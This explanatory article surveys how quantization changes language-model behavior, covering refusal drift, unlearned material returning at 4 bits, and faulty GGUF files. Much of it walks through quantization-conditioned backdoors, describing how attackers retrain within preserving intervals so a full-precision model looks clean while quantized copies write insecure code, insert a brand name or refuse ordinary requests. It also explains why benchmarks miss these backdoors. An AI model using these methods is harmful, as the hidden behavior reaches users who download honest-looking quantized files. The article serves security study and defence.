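Fewer bits can also make a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that refusals do not always change in one direction as compression increases. A steady refusal rate can also hide changes in which requests a model refuses, just as a steady accuracy score can hide changes in which questions it gets right. The clearest figures for this come from quantizing the KV cache (the working memory in which a model keeps the processed conversation) rather than the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), DeepSeek-7B refused 51.9% of harmful requests before 4-bit quantization and 49.7% after, but it complied with 13.3% of those it had previously refused.

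Kadadekar looked inside the models for a cause, without much success. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's activations. That direction barely changed in any of the AWQ and GPTQ copies (cosine similarity stayed above 0.97), even where refusals had fallen sharply.

For truthfulness and bias, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, provide recent figures on Qwen3-4B. All are percentages, and the 4-bit column refers to plain rounding:

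| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Correct answers on a social-bias test (BBQ) | 42.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Correct moral judgments (ETHICS) | 68.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Deceptive requests fulfilled (DeceptionBench) | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |

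The tests used samples of 300 questions, so a four-point difference is about 13 answers and could easily be chance. Deception rose 11 points at 4 bits, which is harder to attribute to chance, while truthfulness hardly changed.

At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfill rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of its responses that were repetitive loops also rose, from 3% to 42%, so much of the apparent compliance was probably gibberish that the AI judge misclassified.

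### Unlearned material that returns

Quantization can bring back material that developers have trained a model to suppress, such as copyrighted text or private details. When developers need to remove such material, retraining without it usually costs too much, so they use unlearning, a short further round of training that suppresses the material and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

In the earlier rounding example, any weight between 0 and 0.60 becomes 0.30. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.23, the full-precision model changes but the quantized copy still contains 0.30. Unlearning methods are designed to make small changes so that the model keeps its other abilities. The experiments in MUSE, a standard benchmark for unlearning, used a learning rate (which governs the size of each training step) one-thirtieth of the peak rate Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

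Quantization rounds all the weights within a given range to the same value. If unlearning moves only the few weights near the edge of their range into a new one, quantizing the unlearned model produces almost the same file as quantizing the original, including the unwanted knowledge. At 8 bits the ranges are 16 times narrower than at 4 bits, so many more weights cross and more of the edit remains.

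In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that quantization can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. They applied six unlearning methods to two models, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect other knowledge. They then tested how well each model could continue passages word for word and answer questions about their content. With the four constrained methods, the models kept on average 21% of the material they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% when quantized to 4 bits.

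In one case, the Harry Potter model scored 99.8 out of 100 for reproducing the text before unlearning and 13.0 afterwards. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits left the score almost unchanged at 12.4, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. This is about 89% of the 85.3 that the original model scored at 4 bits.

A control model trained without the novels supports the rounding explanation. It scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so quantization was restoring memorized text rather than creating it. Zhang and colleagues found that GPTQ and AWQ did not prevent this recovery any better than plain rounding. On the news articles, the same unlearning method's score for answering questions about forgotten content rose from 27.1 to between 49 and 51 with all three. One unconstrained unlearning method left nothing to recover, but it had also erased the knowledge the model was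 supposed to keep.

The obvious remedy is a larger edit, but that risks more damage. SURE, the repair Zhang and colleagues propose, takes bigger training steps but confines them to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted material. In the Harry Potter case, it cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the comparison model's. However, the score for related knowledge, which the model should have kept, also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

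In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the unlearned model tolerates actual quantization. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles at 4 bits, their model scored 33.0 on questions about forgotten content, against 34.6 with SURE and 50.9 with neither method. A model that never saw the articles scores 36.0, so by this measure little was left to recover. Their model also kept more of its other knowledge than SURE's (38.9 against 32.5), though it reproduced slightly more of the forgotten text word for word.

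Another approach puts the whole edit into a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and merges it into the model before quantization. This concentrates the change, so more of it crosses rounding boundaries. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) report forgetting scores near zero at 4 bits for one method on the Harry Potter novels. With another method, the adapter raised the score for knowledge worth keeping from 50.2 to 58.1.

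Unlearning methods also differ in how well their effects survive quantization. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised one of four measures of remembered content from 0 to 71 for the method SimNPO. For another method, RMU, all four measures fell, although RMU had removed less than SimNPO before quantization. A developer who tests only the full-precision release can't assume that dangerous knowledge stays removed in the 4-bit copies most people run.

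### Honest copies that don't work

Some quantized copies fail outright. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 327 GGUF files of models that can write code, 305 from the official Ollama library and 22 popular ones from Hugging Face. Patodiya ran each file on 15 programming tasks, then ran the suspicious ones on a 164-task benchmark. Seven files from the official library solved six tasks or fewer, and six of the seven files solved none. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They loaded normally and produced text at normal speed. When asked for a one-line function, one of them wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of it, but no working code.

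In the first version of the study, Patodiya blamed faulty conversion, and Liu and Tsai cite it as having found "silently defective official builds". Patodiya has since withdrawn that diagnosis. Repeating the quantization from the original weights for five of the seven files gave exactly the same quantized weights each time. The files were faithful quantizations made without an importance matrix.

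Adding an importance matrix raised the 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0 to between 106 and 113 of the 164 tasks, compared with 132 for the 4-bit copy. The 1.5-billion-parameter version worked without one, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the quantization recipe alone. Ollama's library was still serving the five files without a warning in October 2026, two months after the test. A file can therefore match its source perfectly and still be useless, which is why Liu and Tsai regard checks of behavior and checks of origin as complementary.

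Other faults come from outside the weights. Two of TheBloke's copies of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B contain no chat template, so Ollama uses a generic one that differs from the model's own. Nearly all their answers continued into invented turns of conversation. With the right template, the same two files solved 98 and 101 tasks, up from 16 and 18.

Files may also lack the name of their pre-tokenizer, the rule for splitting text before the tokenizer handles it. In 2024, llama.cpp's maintainers found that many older files lacked the name and that the default rule was wrong "in almost all cases". Of the 305 Ollama files, 26 still lack it. Fourteen of these work anyway, but the other 12, all copies of DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, do badly even at 16 bits, and Patodiya could not establish why.

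### Telling drift from planted behavior

Ordinary quantization mostly changes answers where the model gave competing options nearly equal probability. These changes go in both directions and usually grow as the number of bits falls. An attacker instead wants to shift the model's answers on one subject reliably toward a chosen outcome, without changing its other behavior.

Li and colleagues measured this difference using adapters mounted on a quantized model. For each decision, they subtracted the correct answer's score from the score of the answer an attacker would want. When they quantized the underlying model with NF4, the honest adapter's results stayed close to their full-precision values, but the planted adapter's results shifted from favoring the correct answer to favoring the attacker's.

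The size of a change is weaker evidence, because Llama 3.2 1B lost most of its refusals in Kadadekar's tests with no attacker involved. Failed unlearning is even harder to distinguish from an attack, because it produces a large change in one direction on one subject and depends on the same room between rounding boundaries that an attacker can exploit. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how the source model was trained, and a quantized file contains no reliable record of that.

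## How a model can be built to misbehave only after quantization

Whoever trains a model sets the value of each weight before quantization rounds it, and so has some control over what rounding will do. An attacker can use that control to create a quantization-conditioned backdoor, a harmful behavior that stays hidden at full precision and appears once someone quantizes the model.

Researchers built the first such models for image recognition in 2021. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues adapted the technique to language models. Their method trains the harmful version first and then hides it.

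### The first attempts, on image classifiers

A backdoored image classifier usually gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner, appears in the picture. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) describe their work as the first to hide such a backdoor through compression. They imagined an app developer who downloads a model from a repository that checks every upload for backdoors, then compresses it for a phone, relying on the repository's check. The square had no effect on their classifiers at full precision but triggered the backdoor after the classifiers were quantized to 8 bits.

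In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) first checked whether large differences in behavior between a model and its quantized copy arise easily. In 40 trials, they added random noise to the weights of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and quantization then lowered its accuracy by at most 13 percentage points. In 40 classifiers with an ordinary backdoor, quantization changed the trigger's success rate by about 10 points on average. An attacker who wanted a bigger difference would have to train the model to produce it.

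Hong and colleagues built such models by reversing the purpose of quantization-aware training, which developers use to make models tolerate rounding. The technique simulates the quantized model during training and adjusts the weights to reduce the simulated model's errors. They instead trained for correct answers at full precision and wrong answers in the simulated model. One of their ResNet18 classifiers correctly classified 93.2% of the pictures in CIFAR10, a standard test with ten categories, at full precision. At 8 bits it classified 10.0% correctly, which is no better than guessing. A version trained without the attack scored 93.6% at both precisions.

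The damage could also be selective. Another ResNet18 recognized 98.9% of the pictures in one category at full precision and none of them at 8 bits, while still getting 92.4% of the other pictures right. With a white-square trigger, the classifier assigned 11.3% of marked pictures to the attacker's category at full precision and 99.2% at 8 bits. (About a tenth of the pictures belong to that category anyway, so 11.3% means almost no effect.)

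An attacker may not need to control the whole training process. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, with five dishonest participants out of 100. The trigger's success rate in the 4-bit copy rose from 20% to 81%.

However, the method was unreliable. With VGG16, another common classifier, the trigger worked on 29.3% of pictures at full precision, 30.8% at 8 bits and 96.2% at 4 bits, so the backdoor was partly visible in the release and hardly stronger in the 8-bit copy. The attack by Tian and colleagues was also unreliable. Its success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behavior appears, was 99.7% for VGG-16 on CIFAR10 and varied little between runs, but for ResNet-18 on the same pictures it averaged 80.0%, plus or minus 37.2 points.

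### Why joint training gave way to a staged method

Both groups trained the full-precision model and its quantized copy at the same time. The two share one set of weights, so a change that adds or removes the behavior in one tends to do the same in the other.

Rounding also makes training harder. Most small changes to a weight leave its quantized value the same, but some move it abruptly to the next value. Training works by following gradual improvements, and Tian and colleagues explain that rounding leaves almost none to follow. Quantization-aware training gets around this by calculating each adjustment as if there were no rounding, which is only an approximation.

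Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, also began with joint training but could not make it work reliably. Partway through training, the quantized model's accuracy fell and then fluctuated widely. They could not find a good point to stop because the quantized model was rarely both accurate on ordinary images and responsive to the trigger. They attributed this to the conflict between the training aims.

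They therefore pursued the aims one after the other, first training a classifier with an ordinary backdoor, which its quantized copy inherited. Then they retrained the full-precision version to ignore the trigger, while keeping each weight close enough to its original value to round to the same integer. In their example, 10.8 and 11.2 both round to 11, so retraining can move a weight with either value anywhere between 10.5 and 11.5 without affecting the quantized copy.

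The attack worked in all nine combinations of classifier and image dataset that Ma and colleagues tried. The trigger succeeded on at most 1.04% of images at full precision and at least 98.79% at 8 bits. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within one percentage point of that of classifiers without the backdoor, and the success rate hardly varied over ten repetitions.

Ma and colleagues also ran four backdoor detectors. None found the backdoor in the full-precision classifiers, where it no longer had any effect, but two found it in at least some of the quantized ones. The attack worked on TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two toolkits for running models on phones. When Ma and colleagues reported it, Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changing their software would not prevent it, because the weakness comes from quantizing trained models in general.

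### How far a weight can move

The staged method depends on each weight's preserving interval, the range within which it can move without changing its quantized value. For zero-shot methods such as NF4, an attacker can calculate this interval exactly. Suppose a weight *w*, divided by its block's scale *s*, rounds to the entry α<sub>j</sub> in the method's fixed list. It will round to a different entry only if it passes the midpoint between α<sub>j</sub> and one of its neighbors, so Egashira and colleagues give its interval as:

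*s* · (α<sub>j−1</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>) / 2  <  *w*  <  *s* · (α<sub>j</sub> + α<sub>j+1</sub>) / 2

The lowest and highest entries have a neighbor on only one side. On the other side, the interval for weights that round to them ends at the entry itself, multiplied by the scale.

In the earlier rounding example, the block (0.90, 0.20, -0.40) had a scale of 0.90 and allowed values of -0.90, -0.30, 0.30 and 0.90. The weight 0.20 rounds to 0.30, and it can change to anything between 0 and 0.60, the midpoints between 0.30 and its neighboring values, and still round to 0.30. The weight -0.40 rounds to -0.30, as would any value between -0.60 and 0. The weight 0.90 has to stay fixed because it sets the scale. If it rose to 1.20, the stored block would change from (0.90, 0.30, -0.30) to (1.20, 0.40, -0.40).

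Suppose that one unit in the network adds the two smaller weights and fires if the sum is above 0.25, and that the model writes secure code only when this unit fires. The attacker begins with a harmful model in which the weights are 0.20 and -0.40. They add up to -0.20, so the unit does not fire and the code is insecure. The attacker then retrains the weights to 0.55 and -0.05. The sum is now 0.50, the unit fires, and anyone who tests the full-precision model sees secure code. But both pairs of weights round to 0.30 and -0.30, so in the quantized copy the sum is 0, the unit does not fire, and the model writes insecure code again.

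A language model has billions of these intervals. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe them as the sides of a box in a space with one dimension per weight. All the full-precision models inside the box have the same quantized copy, but Dardini and colleagues prove that they can behave differently. They take one input and one weight that affects the model's output on it. Moving that weight within its interval changes the output but not the quantized copy. The change could be tiny, so experiments are needed to find out whether the same box contains both a harmful model and a well-behaved one.

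An attacker who doesn't know which quantization method people will use can target several at once by keeping each weight inside the overlap of its intervals, but this leaves less room to adjust the weights. Suppose a second method allowed the values -0.90, -0.54, -0.18, 0.18, 0.54 and 0.90. To keep rounding to the same values under this method, the weight 0.20 would have to stay between 0 and 0.36, and -0.40 between -0.72 and -0.36. Combined with the limits from the original method, the largest possible sum of the two weights is 0, so the attacker can't make the unit fire. The attacker would have to correct the behavior elsewhere in the network or stop targeting one of the methods.

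### The attack on language models

Egashira and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune an existing open-weight model and study the common quantization methods, but can't change those methods. The attacker uploads a full-precision model and has no influence over what happens to it afterward.

The attacker first trains the model on examples of the unwanted behavior, adding ordinary material if needed to preserve its general abilities. The model now misbehaves both at full precision and when quantized. The attacker then calculates the preserving intervals and retrains the model on examples of good behavior. After every training step, the attacker moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge, a technique called projected gradient descent. Weights that the targeted methods do not quantize stay frozen.

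If every weight stays within its interval, quantizing the finished model with any of the targeted methods is certain to produce the same harmful copy as before. Retraining could fail to correct the full-precision model's behavior if the intervals were too narrow, but in the experiments they were wide enough.

The attack also takes little computing time. Ma and colleagues had quantized the model repeatedly during retraining and penalized any change in the result. Egashira and colleagues found that the attack works without this step. Leaving it out cut the retraining time for a 1-billion-parameter code-writing model from more than 41 hours to 1 hour 24 minutes. The gap in secure code between the full-precision model and its quantized copies was still at least 53.2 points, compared with at least 56.9 with the penalty. On data-center hardware, training a 3-billion-parameter model took about three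 hours for the insecure-code attack and about one hour for an attack that inserts a brand name.

Later attacks, including the one in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keep the same intervals and stages but change the training objective.

### Insecure code, advertising and needless refusals

Egashira and colleagues planted three kinds of behavior. Except when studying a single quantization method, they targeted LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4 together, so that one upload would misbehave under any of them. The figures below are percentages. A successful attack produces a low score for secure code and a high score for the other behaviors.

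| Measure | Attacked model | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-1b | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Secure code | StarCoder-7b | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| Brand name in answer | Gemma-2b | 0.13 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| Brand name in answer | Phi-2 | 0.13 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
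| Brand name in answer | Phi-3-mini | 0.27 | 72.3 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Needless refusal | Gemma-2b | 0.73 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 30.5 |
| Needless refusal | Phi-2 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

For the code test, Egashira and colleagues used three sizes of StarCoder, an open-weight family of code-writing models, and Microsoft's general-purpose Phi-2. They trained the models to make four kinds of security mistake in Python, including one that lets an outsider run commands on a database. Each model wrote 100 programs for each test task. They discarded any that were not valid code and checked the rest with an automatic analyzer.

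Before the attack, StarCoder-3b wrote secure code 70.5% of the time at full precision and 69.7% of the time under LLM.int8(). After the attack, it did so 82.6% of the time at full precision but only 2.8% under LLM.int8(), a drop that quantization alone can't explain. The full-precision score rose because the retraining had taught the model to write secure code, and an attacker could truthfully advertise that improvement to attract downloads.

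To test advertising, the researchers trained models to mention McDonald's and then gave them 1,500 ordinary instructions. Google's Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in two answers (0.13%) at full precision and in about 1,120 (74.7%) under FP4. The refusal test also used 1,500 ordinary instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether the model had declined to answer and given a reason. Gemma-2b did so in 0.73% of cases at full precision and 39.1% under FP4. Quantization alone can cause some refusals, but far fewer, since an unattacked Gemma-2b refused 5.0% of the time under FP4.

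Earlier safety training did not protect Phi-3-mini, another Microsoft model. Its brand mentions rose from 0.27% at full precision to 72.3% under LLM.int8(). However, safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and naming a restaurant chain is not dangerous, so the result doesn't show whether the method can also undo refusals.

Seo, Park and Park (2026) repeated the attack in *ReQOR* on four newer chat models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. At full precision, the attacked models fulfilled none of 150 harmful requests. Once quantized, they fulfilled between 82% and 89% of them, averaged over the same three methods.

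Their results for the original behaviors were weaker. Brand mentions rose from less than 1% to between 16% and 38%, and needless refusals from 1–2% to between 11% and 21%. Both the models and the training differed from those of 2024, and the experiments do not show which difference explains the weaker results. The planted behavior still appeared in every quantized model, but the 74.7% for Gemma-2b does not reliably predict how well the same attack would work on another model.

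### How little the benchmarks reveal

Most benchmark scores gave little sign of the attack. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Phi-3-mini scored 70.7% before the attack and 70.6% afterwards at full precision. Quantized copies of the attacked model scored between 66.8% and 69.7%. StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test before the attack and 23.6% afterwards. Quantized copies of the attacked model solved 19.5 to 20.9%, and quantized copies of the original solved 19.5 to 20.1%. HumanEval checks whether a program works, so insecure code can still pass.

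StarCoder's MMLU scores barely changed, but this is less informative than it looks. At 25 to 28%, the scores were already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall.

A stricter test compares the attacked copies with unattacked copies quantized by the same method. The FP4 copy of the Gemma-2b model with the planted brand name scored 34.7% on MMLU, compared with 34.8% for an unattacked version. But Phi-2 lost ability in the code attack. Its FP4 copy scored 49.2% on MMLU, six points below an unattacked FP4 copy, and solved fewer programming problems (41.7% compared with 47.8%).

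Someone who made that comparison might notice a loss, but the loss wouldn't indicate insecure code or even an attack. Fine-tuning often reduces a model's general ability, and benign instruction training had lowered Gemma-2b's MMLU score by about three points. Public leaderboards that test only the full-precision release would not show the quantized copy's losses.

### Why the limits on each weight matter

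Egashira and colleagues also retrained StarCoder-1b without confining its weights to their intervals. The full-precision model again learned to write secure code, but this time at least one quantized copy also wrote secure code. The smallest gap in security between the full-precision model and a quantized copy fell from 53.2 points to -3.6, so that copy was slightly more secure than the full-precision model. Without the intervals, retraining had moved enough weights across rounding boundaries for the improvement to survive quantization.

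The published result is only the smallest gap among the three quantization methods. The 4-bit copies might have kept more of the planted behavior than the 8-bit copy, just as unlearned material is more likely to return at 4 bits. But an attacker deliberately keeps the weights inside their quantization intervals, which unlearning does only by accident.

The permitted changes are small. LLM.int8() treats each row of weights as a block and allows 255 evenly spaced values between the negative and positive of the row's largest weight, so each preserving interval is at most about 0.8% of that weight's magnitude. The uploaded StarCoder-3b had to stay within the intervals for LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, so no weight had moved by more than about 0.8% of the largest weight in its row since the harmful stage. These changes were enough to turn a model that wrote mostly insecure code into one that wrote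 secure code 82.6% of the time.

Such small changes can have a large effect because training optimizes them together. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel, so 4,096 of them add up to only about 64 times a typical error, but 4,096 changes that all push the sum the same way add up to 4,096 times a typical change. Retraining selects for changes that reinforce one another this way, and quantization then removes them all at once. Adding random noise to AlexNet had little effect because the noise wasn't coordinated.

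Large weights give an attacker more room to change the other weights in a block, because the width of each interval is proportional to the block's scale, which is its largest weight. If the 0.90 in the example were 1.80, the weight 0.20 could move between 0 and 1.20 instead of 0 and 0.60. Egashira and colleagues found that Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b and intervals nearly twice as wide. The attack also produced a larger gap in secure code in Phi-2, up to 80.1 points compared with 56.3 in StarCoder-1b.

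The formula makes this explanation plausible, but comparing two models can't establish how much it matters. Phi-2 is also bigger and was trained differently. StarCoder-3b had a gap of 79.8 points, almost the same as Phi-2's, but the researchers did not report its interval widths.

Comparing attacks on the same model gives clearer evidence that wider intervals help the attacker clean up the full-precision version. When the attack on StarCoder-1b had to work for all three quantization methods, which left the narrowest intervals, the full-precision model wrote secure code 79.8% of the time. The figure rose to 84.0% when the attack targeted only LLM.int8(), and to about 95% when it targeted only FP4 or NF4. The quantized copies were equally insecure in every case, because the attacker had fixed their behavior before the retraining began. Phi-2 did not show this pattern. Its full-precision version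 wrote secure code about 98% of the time whichever methods the attack targeted, presumably because even the narrowest intervals left enough room.

### What the 2024 experiments did not test

The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try models with around 70 billion, which many people also run in quantized form. A larger model gives the attacker more weights to adjust, but that alone doesn't show the attack would be easier.

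The code results are also narrow. The test tasks covered the same four security mistakes as the training, so they don't show whether the quantized models would make others. The advertising and the refusals were easy to notice, and a user who saw a restaurant chain mentioned in most answers would soon suspect something. Insecure code is more worrying because it may work normally and go unnoticed.

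Confining a language model's misbehavior to a rare phrase or subject would make it much harder to find by testing the quantized copy. The study did not try this, but Ma and colleagues had done something similar with an image classifier. Their trigger worked only on pictures from certain categories, and it succeeded 0.60% of the time at full precision and 97.50% of the time after quantization.

The study's main limitation is that it covered only zero-shot methods, not the more widely used k-quants. A k-quant's scale depends on all the weights in the block, so an attacker can no longer preserve it by freezing the largest weight, and exact intervals are impractical to calculate. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues used approximate intervals instead.

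## Attacks on GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ, the formats people download

Most of the quantized files people download come from optimization-based methods, which the 2024 attack could not target. A k-quant searches for its scales, GPTQ adjusts weights while it rounds, and AWQ rescales whole channels before rounding, so an attacker can't work out beforehand exactly how each weight will round. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al.) showed that an approximate estimate of the rounding is enough to attack k-quants. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira et al., 2026) used a different method that also works on GPTQ, AWQ and the i-quants.

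### How a k-quant chooses its scales

To rebuild a weight from a k-quant, the program multiplies the weight's stored code, a whole number, by the block's scale and adds the block's offset. In Q4_K, the main type in a Q4_K_M file, the codes run from 0 to 15 and each block holds 32 weights. For each block, llama.cpp looks for the codes *q*, the scale *s* and the offset *m* that make this sum as small as possible:

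*L* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> · (*w*<sub>i</sub> − (*s* · *q*<sub>i</sub> + *m*))²

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is an original weight and *a*<sub>i</sub> is its importance, which determines how much its error counts. The expression inside the outer brackets is the rounding error of one weight. Squaring it makes large errors count for more, so an error of 0.02 counts as much as four errors of 0.01. At 4 and 5 bits, a weight's importance is its magnitude plus the root mean square of its block, so large weights count for more but weights near zero still count. At 3 and 6 bits, the importance is the square of the weight, and there is no offset. Q2_K minimizes absolute errors rather than squared ones.

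The search starts with a scale that spreads the 16 codes evenly between the block's smallest and largest weights, then tries 21 slightly different scales. For each one, it rounds the weights to codes and uses linear regression to fit a straight line to the weights plotted against their codes. The line's slope becomes the new scale, and its intercept becomes the new offset. The search keeps the scale and offset that give the lowest error.

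After that, llama.cpp rounds the scales. The eight blocks of a superblock share one unit, which depends on the largest of their scales, and each block stores its scale as a 6-bit multiple of that unit. The program rounds the offsets the same way, then rounds all 256 weights again using the rounded scales and offsets.

### Why exact intervals fail

The 2024 attack kept a block's scale fixed by leaving its largest weight unchanged, which doesn't work when the scale depends on every weight. In this example, the earlier block (0.90, 0.20, -0.40) has four allowed values with the codes -3, -1, 1 and 3, and all three weights are equally important. With no offset, the best scale is Σ*wq* / Σ*q*² = 3.30 / 11 = 0.30, where *w* is a weight and *q* is its code. The stored values are (0.90, 0.30, -0.30), as before.

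Under the fixed rule, the attacker could raise the 0.20 weight to 0.55 without changing the quantized copy. Under the fitted rule, the same increase raises the best scale to 3.65 / 11, or 0.33, which changes all three stored values, to (1.00, 0.33, -0.33), even though the largest weight stays the same.

The effect can spread beyond the block. If this block has the largest scale in its superblock, the shared unit changes too, which changes how all 256 weights are rounded. A small change to one weight can also change which candidate scale the search selects. The safe range for each weight therefore depends on the final values of all the others, and the attacker is changing billions of weights at once.

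Egashira and colleagues tried the older approach anyway on Qwen2.5-1.5B. During retraining, they froze the largest and smallest weights in each block and let the others move as far as simple rounding would allow. The retraining removed the planted behavior from both the full-precision model and the Q6_K copy, each of which mentioned McDonald's, the planted brand name, in 0.1% of answers.

### Intervals taken from the rounding error

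*Mind the Gap* replaces the exact interval with a smaller one that the attacker can measure. The attacker quantizes the harmful model once and compares each weight with its rounded value. During retraining, each weight may move only between its original value and its rounded value. A weight of 0.20 that rounds to 0.30 may move between 0.20 and 0.30, whereas its exact interval under simple rounding was 0 to 0.60.

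Every permitted change moves a weight closer to its rounded value, so the existing codes and scales fit better and the search usually finds them again, though not always. Suppose two equally important weights of -1 and 1 share the rounded value 0, which minimizes their squared error. If retraining moves them to -0.2 and 0.4, both are closer to 0, but the best shared value is now 0.1.

The attacker limits such shifts by freezing the largest and smallest weights in each block, along with the blocks that determine the superblock's shared units. Between 75% and 82% of the weights can still change. When Egashira and colleagues added random noise to Llama 3.1 8B within the permitted ranges, 12.1% of the rounded values changed at 4 bits and 1.7% at 6 bits.

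Each weight ends up between its value in the harmful full-precision model and its value in the harmful quantized copy. These ranges still leave room for good behavior because the attacker chooses which weights move. For example, two weights of 0.20 and 0.40 that both round to 0.30 add up to 0.60 before and after rounding. If only the first moves to 0.30, the sum is 0.70, and if only the second does, it is 0.50. A layer adds up thousands of such terms, so the attacker can push its output well away from what either harmful version would produce.

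The new ranges are on average three to four times narrower than exact intervals, judging by LLM.int8() and NF4, for which both can be calculated. This is roughly expected, because a weight placed at random in an interval lies on average a quarter of the interval's width from the middle. Narrower ranges make it harder to remove the malicious behavior from the full-precision model. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B and LLM.int8(), the retrained model wrote secure code 87.9% of the time with exact intervals and 73.5% with the new ranges, both above the original model's 69.3%.

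Quantizing to fewer bits also widens the ranges. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new ranges for Q4_K averaged 0.00058, compared with 0.00035 for the exact intervals under LLM.int8(). The 2024 attack had already succeeded against LLM.int8() on other models.

### An honest quantizer makes the harmful copy

The attacker in *Mind the Gap* uploads only a full-precision model, which passes its tests. A community member with no part in the attack converts it to GGUF with the standard tools and uploads the resulting files under their own name for users to download.

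Most of the signals users rely on are then accurate but don't reveal the harmful behavior. The quantizer deserves their good reputation, the model card describes what they did, and the tag points to the right source model. A second quantizer who converts the same release will also produce a harmful copy, so agreement between publishers isn't evidence that the model is safe.

The attacker needs someone to adopt the model, and the retraining makes that easier. Llama 3.1 8B wrote secure code 71.5% of the time before the attack and at least 99.7% of the time afterwards at full precision. The full-precision model's scores on two programming tests changed by no more than two points, one rising and the other falling, so it would look like a more secure release of about the same ability. Accounts that convert thousands of little-known models, apparently without trying each one, might convert it even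 without these results.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Egashira and colleagues planted the same three behaviors as in 2024. They first prepared a separate model for each of five GGUF types, then a single model meant to show the behaviors under all nine. The table gives percentages for both setups. When an attack succeeds, the quantized copies score low on secure code and high on the other two behaviors.

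| Version tested | Secure code: one type | Secure code: all types | Brand name: one type | Brand name: all types | Needless refusal: one type | Needless refusal: all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99.7–100 | 100 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.6 |
| Q2_K | 19.9 | 23.1 | 48.5 | 25.1 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Q3_K_S | – | 11.3 | – | 23.9 | – | 21.1 |
| Q3_K_M | 13.5 | 27.3 | 78.1 | 57.9 | 25.3 | 24.6 |
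| Q3_K_L | – | 25.0 | – | 62.1 | – | 31.7 |
| Q4_K_S | – | 44.4 | – | 79.1 | – | 24.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 20.0 | 36.1 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Q5_K_S | – | 36.7 | – | 85.9 | – | 22.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 17.9 | 32.6 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 21.7 | 22.1 |
| Q6_K | 19.0 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 55.9 | 25.9 | 23.5 |

The model prepared for Q4_K_M wrote secure code 99.9% of the time at full precision but only 20.0% of the time once quantized. In the brand test, mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%. The larger Q6_K copy gave users no real protection, since it wrote secure code only 19.0% of the time.

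Ordinary quantization explains little of this, except at the smallest size. The original, unattacked model wrote secure code 70.1% of the time when quantized to Q4_K_M and 76.3% at Q6_K, but only 47.0% at Q2_K.

The attack was hard to detect from benchmark scores. The Q4_K_M copy that wrote insecure code scored almost the same on MMLU as the untampered one (64.6% against 65.0%) and solved more of the HumanEval programming problems (36.5% against 32.4%). Its score for truthful answers was about six points lower, at 43.1%.

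Results for the smaller models were similar for code but weaker for advertising. At Q4_K_M, Qwen2.5-3B wrote secure code 9.1% of the time and mentioned McDonald's in 59.9% of answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 12.5% and 40.2%.

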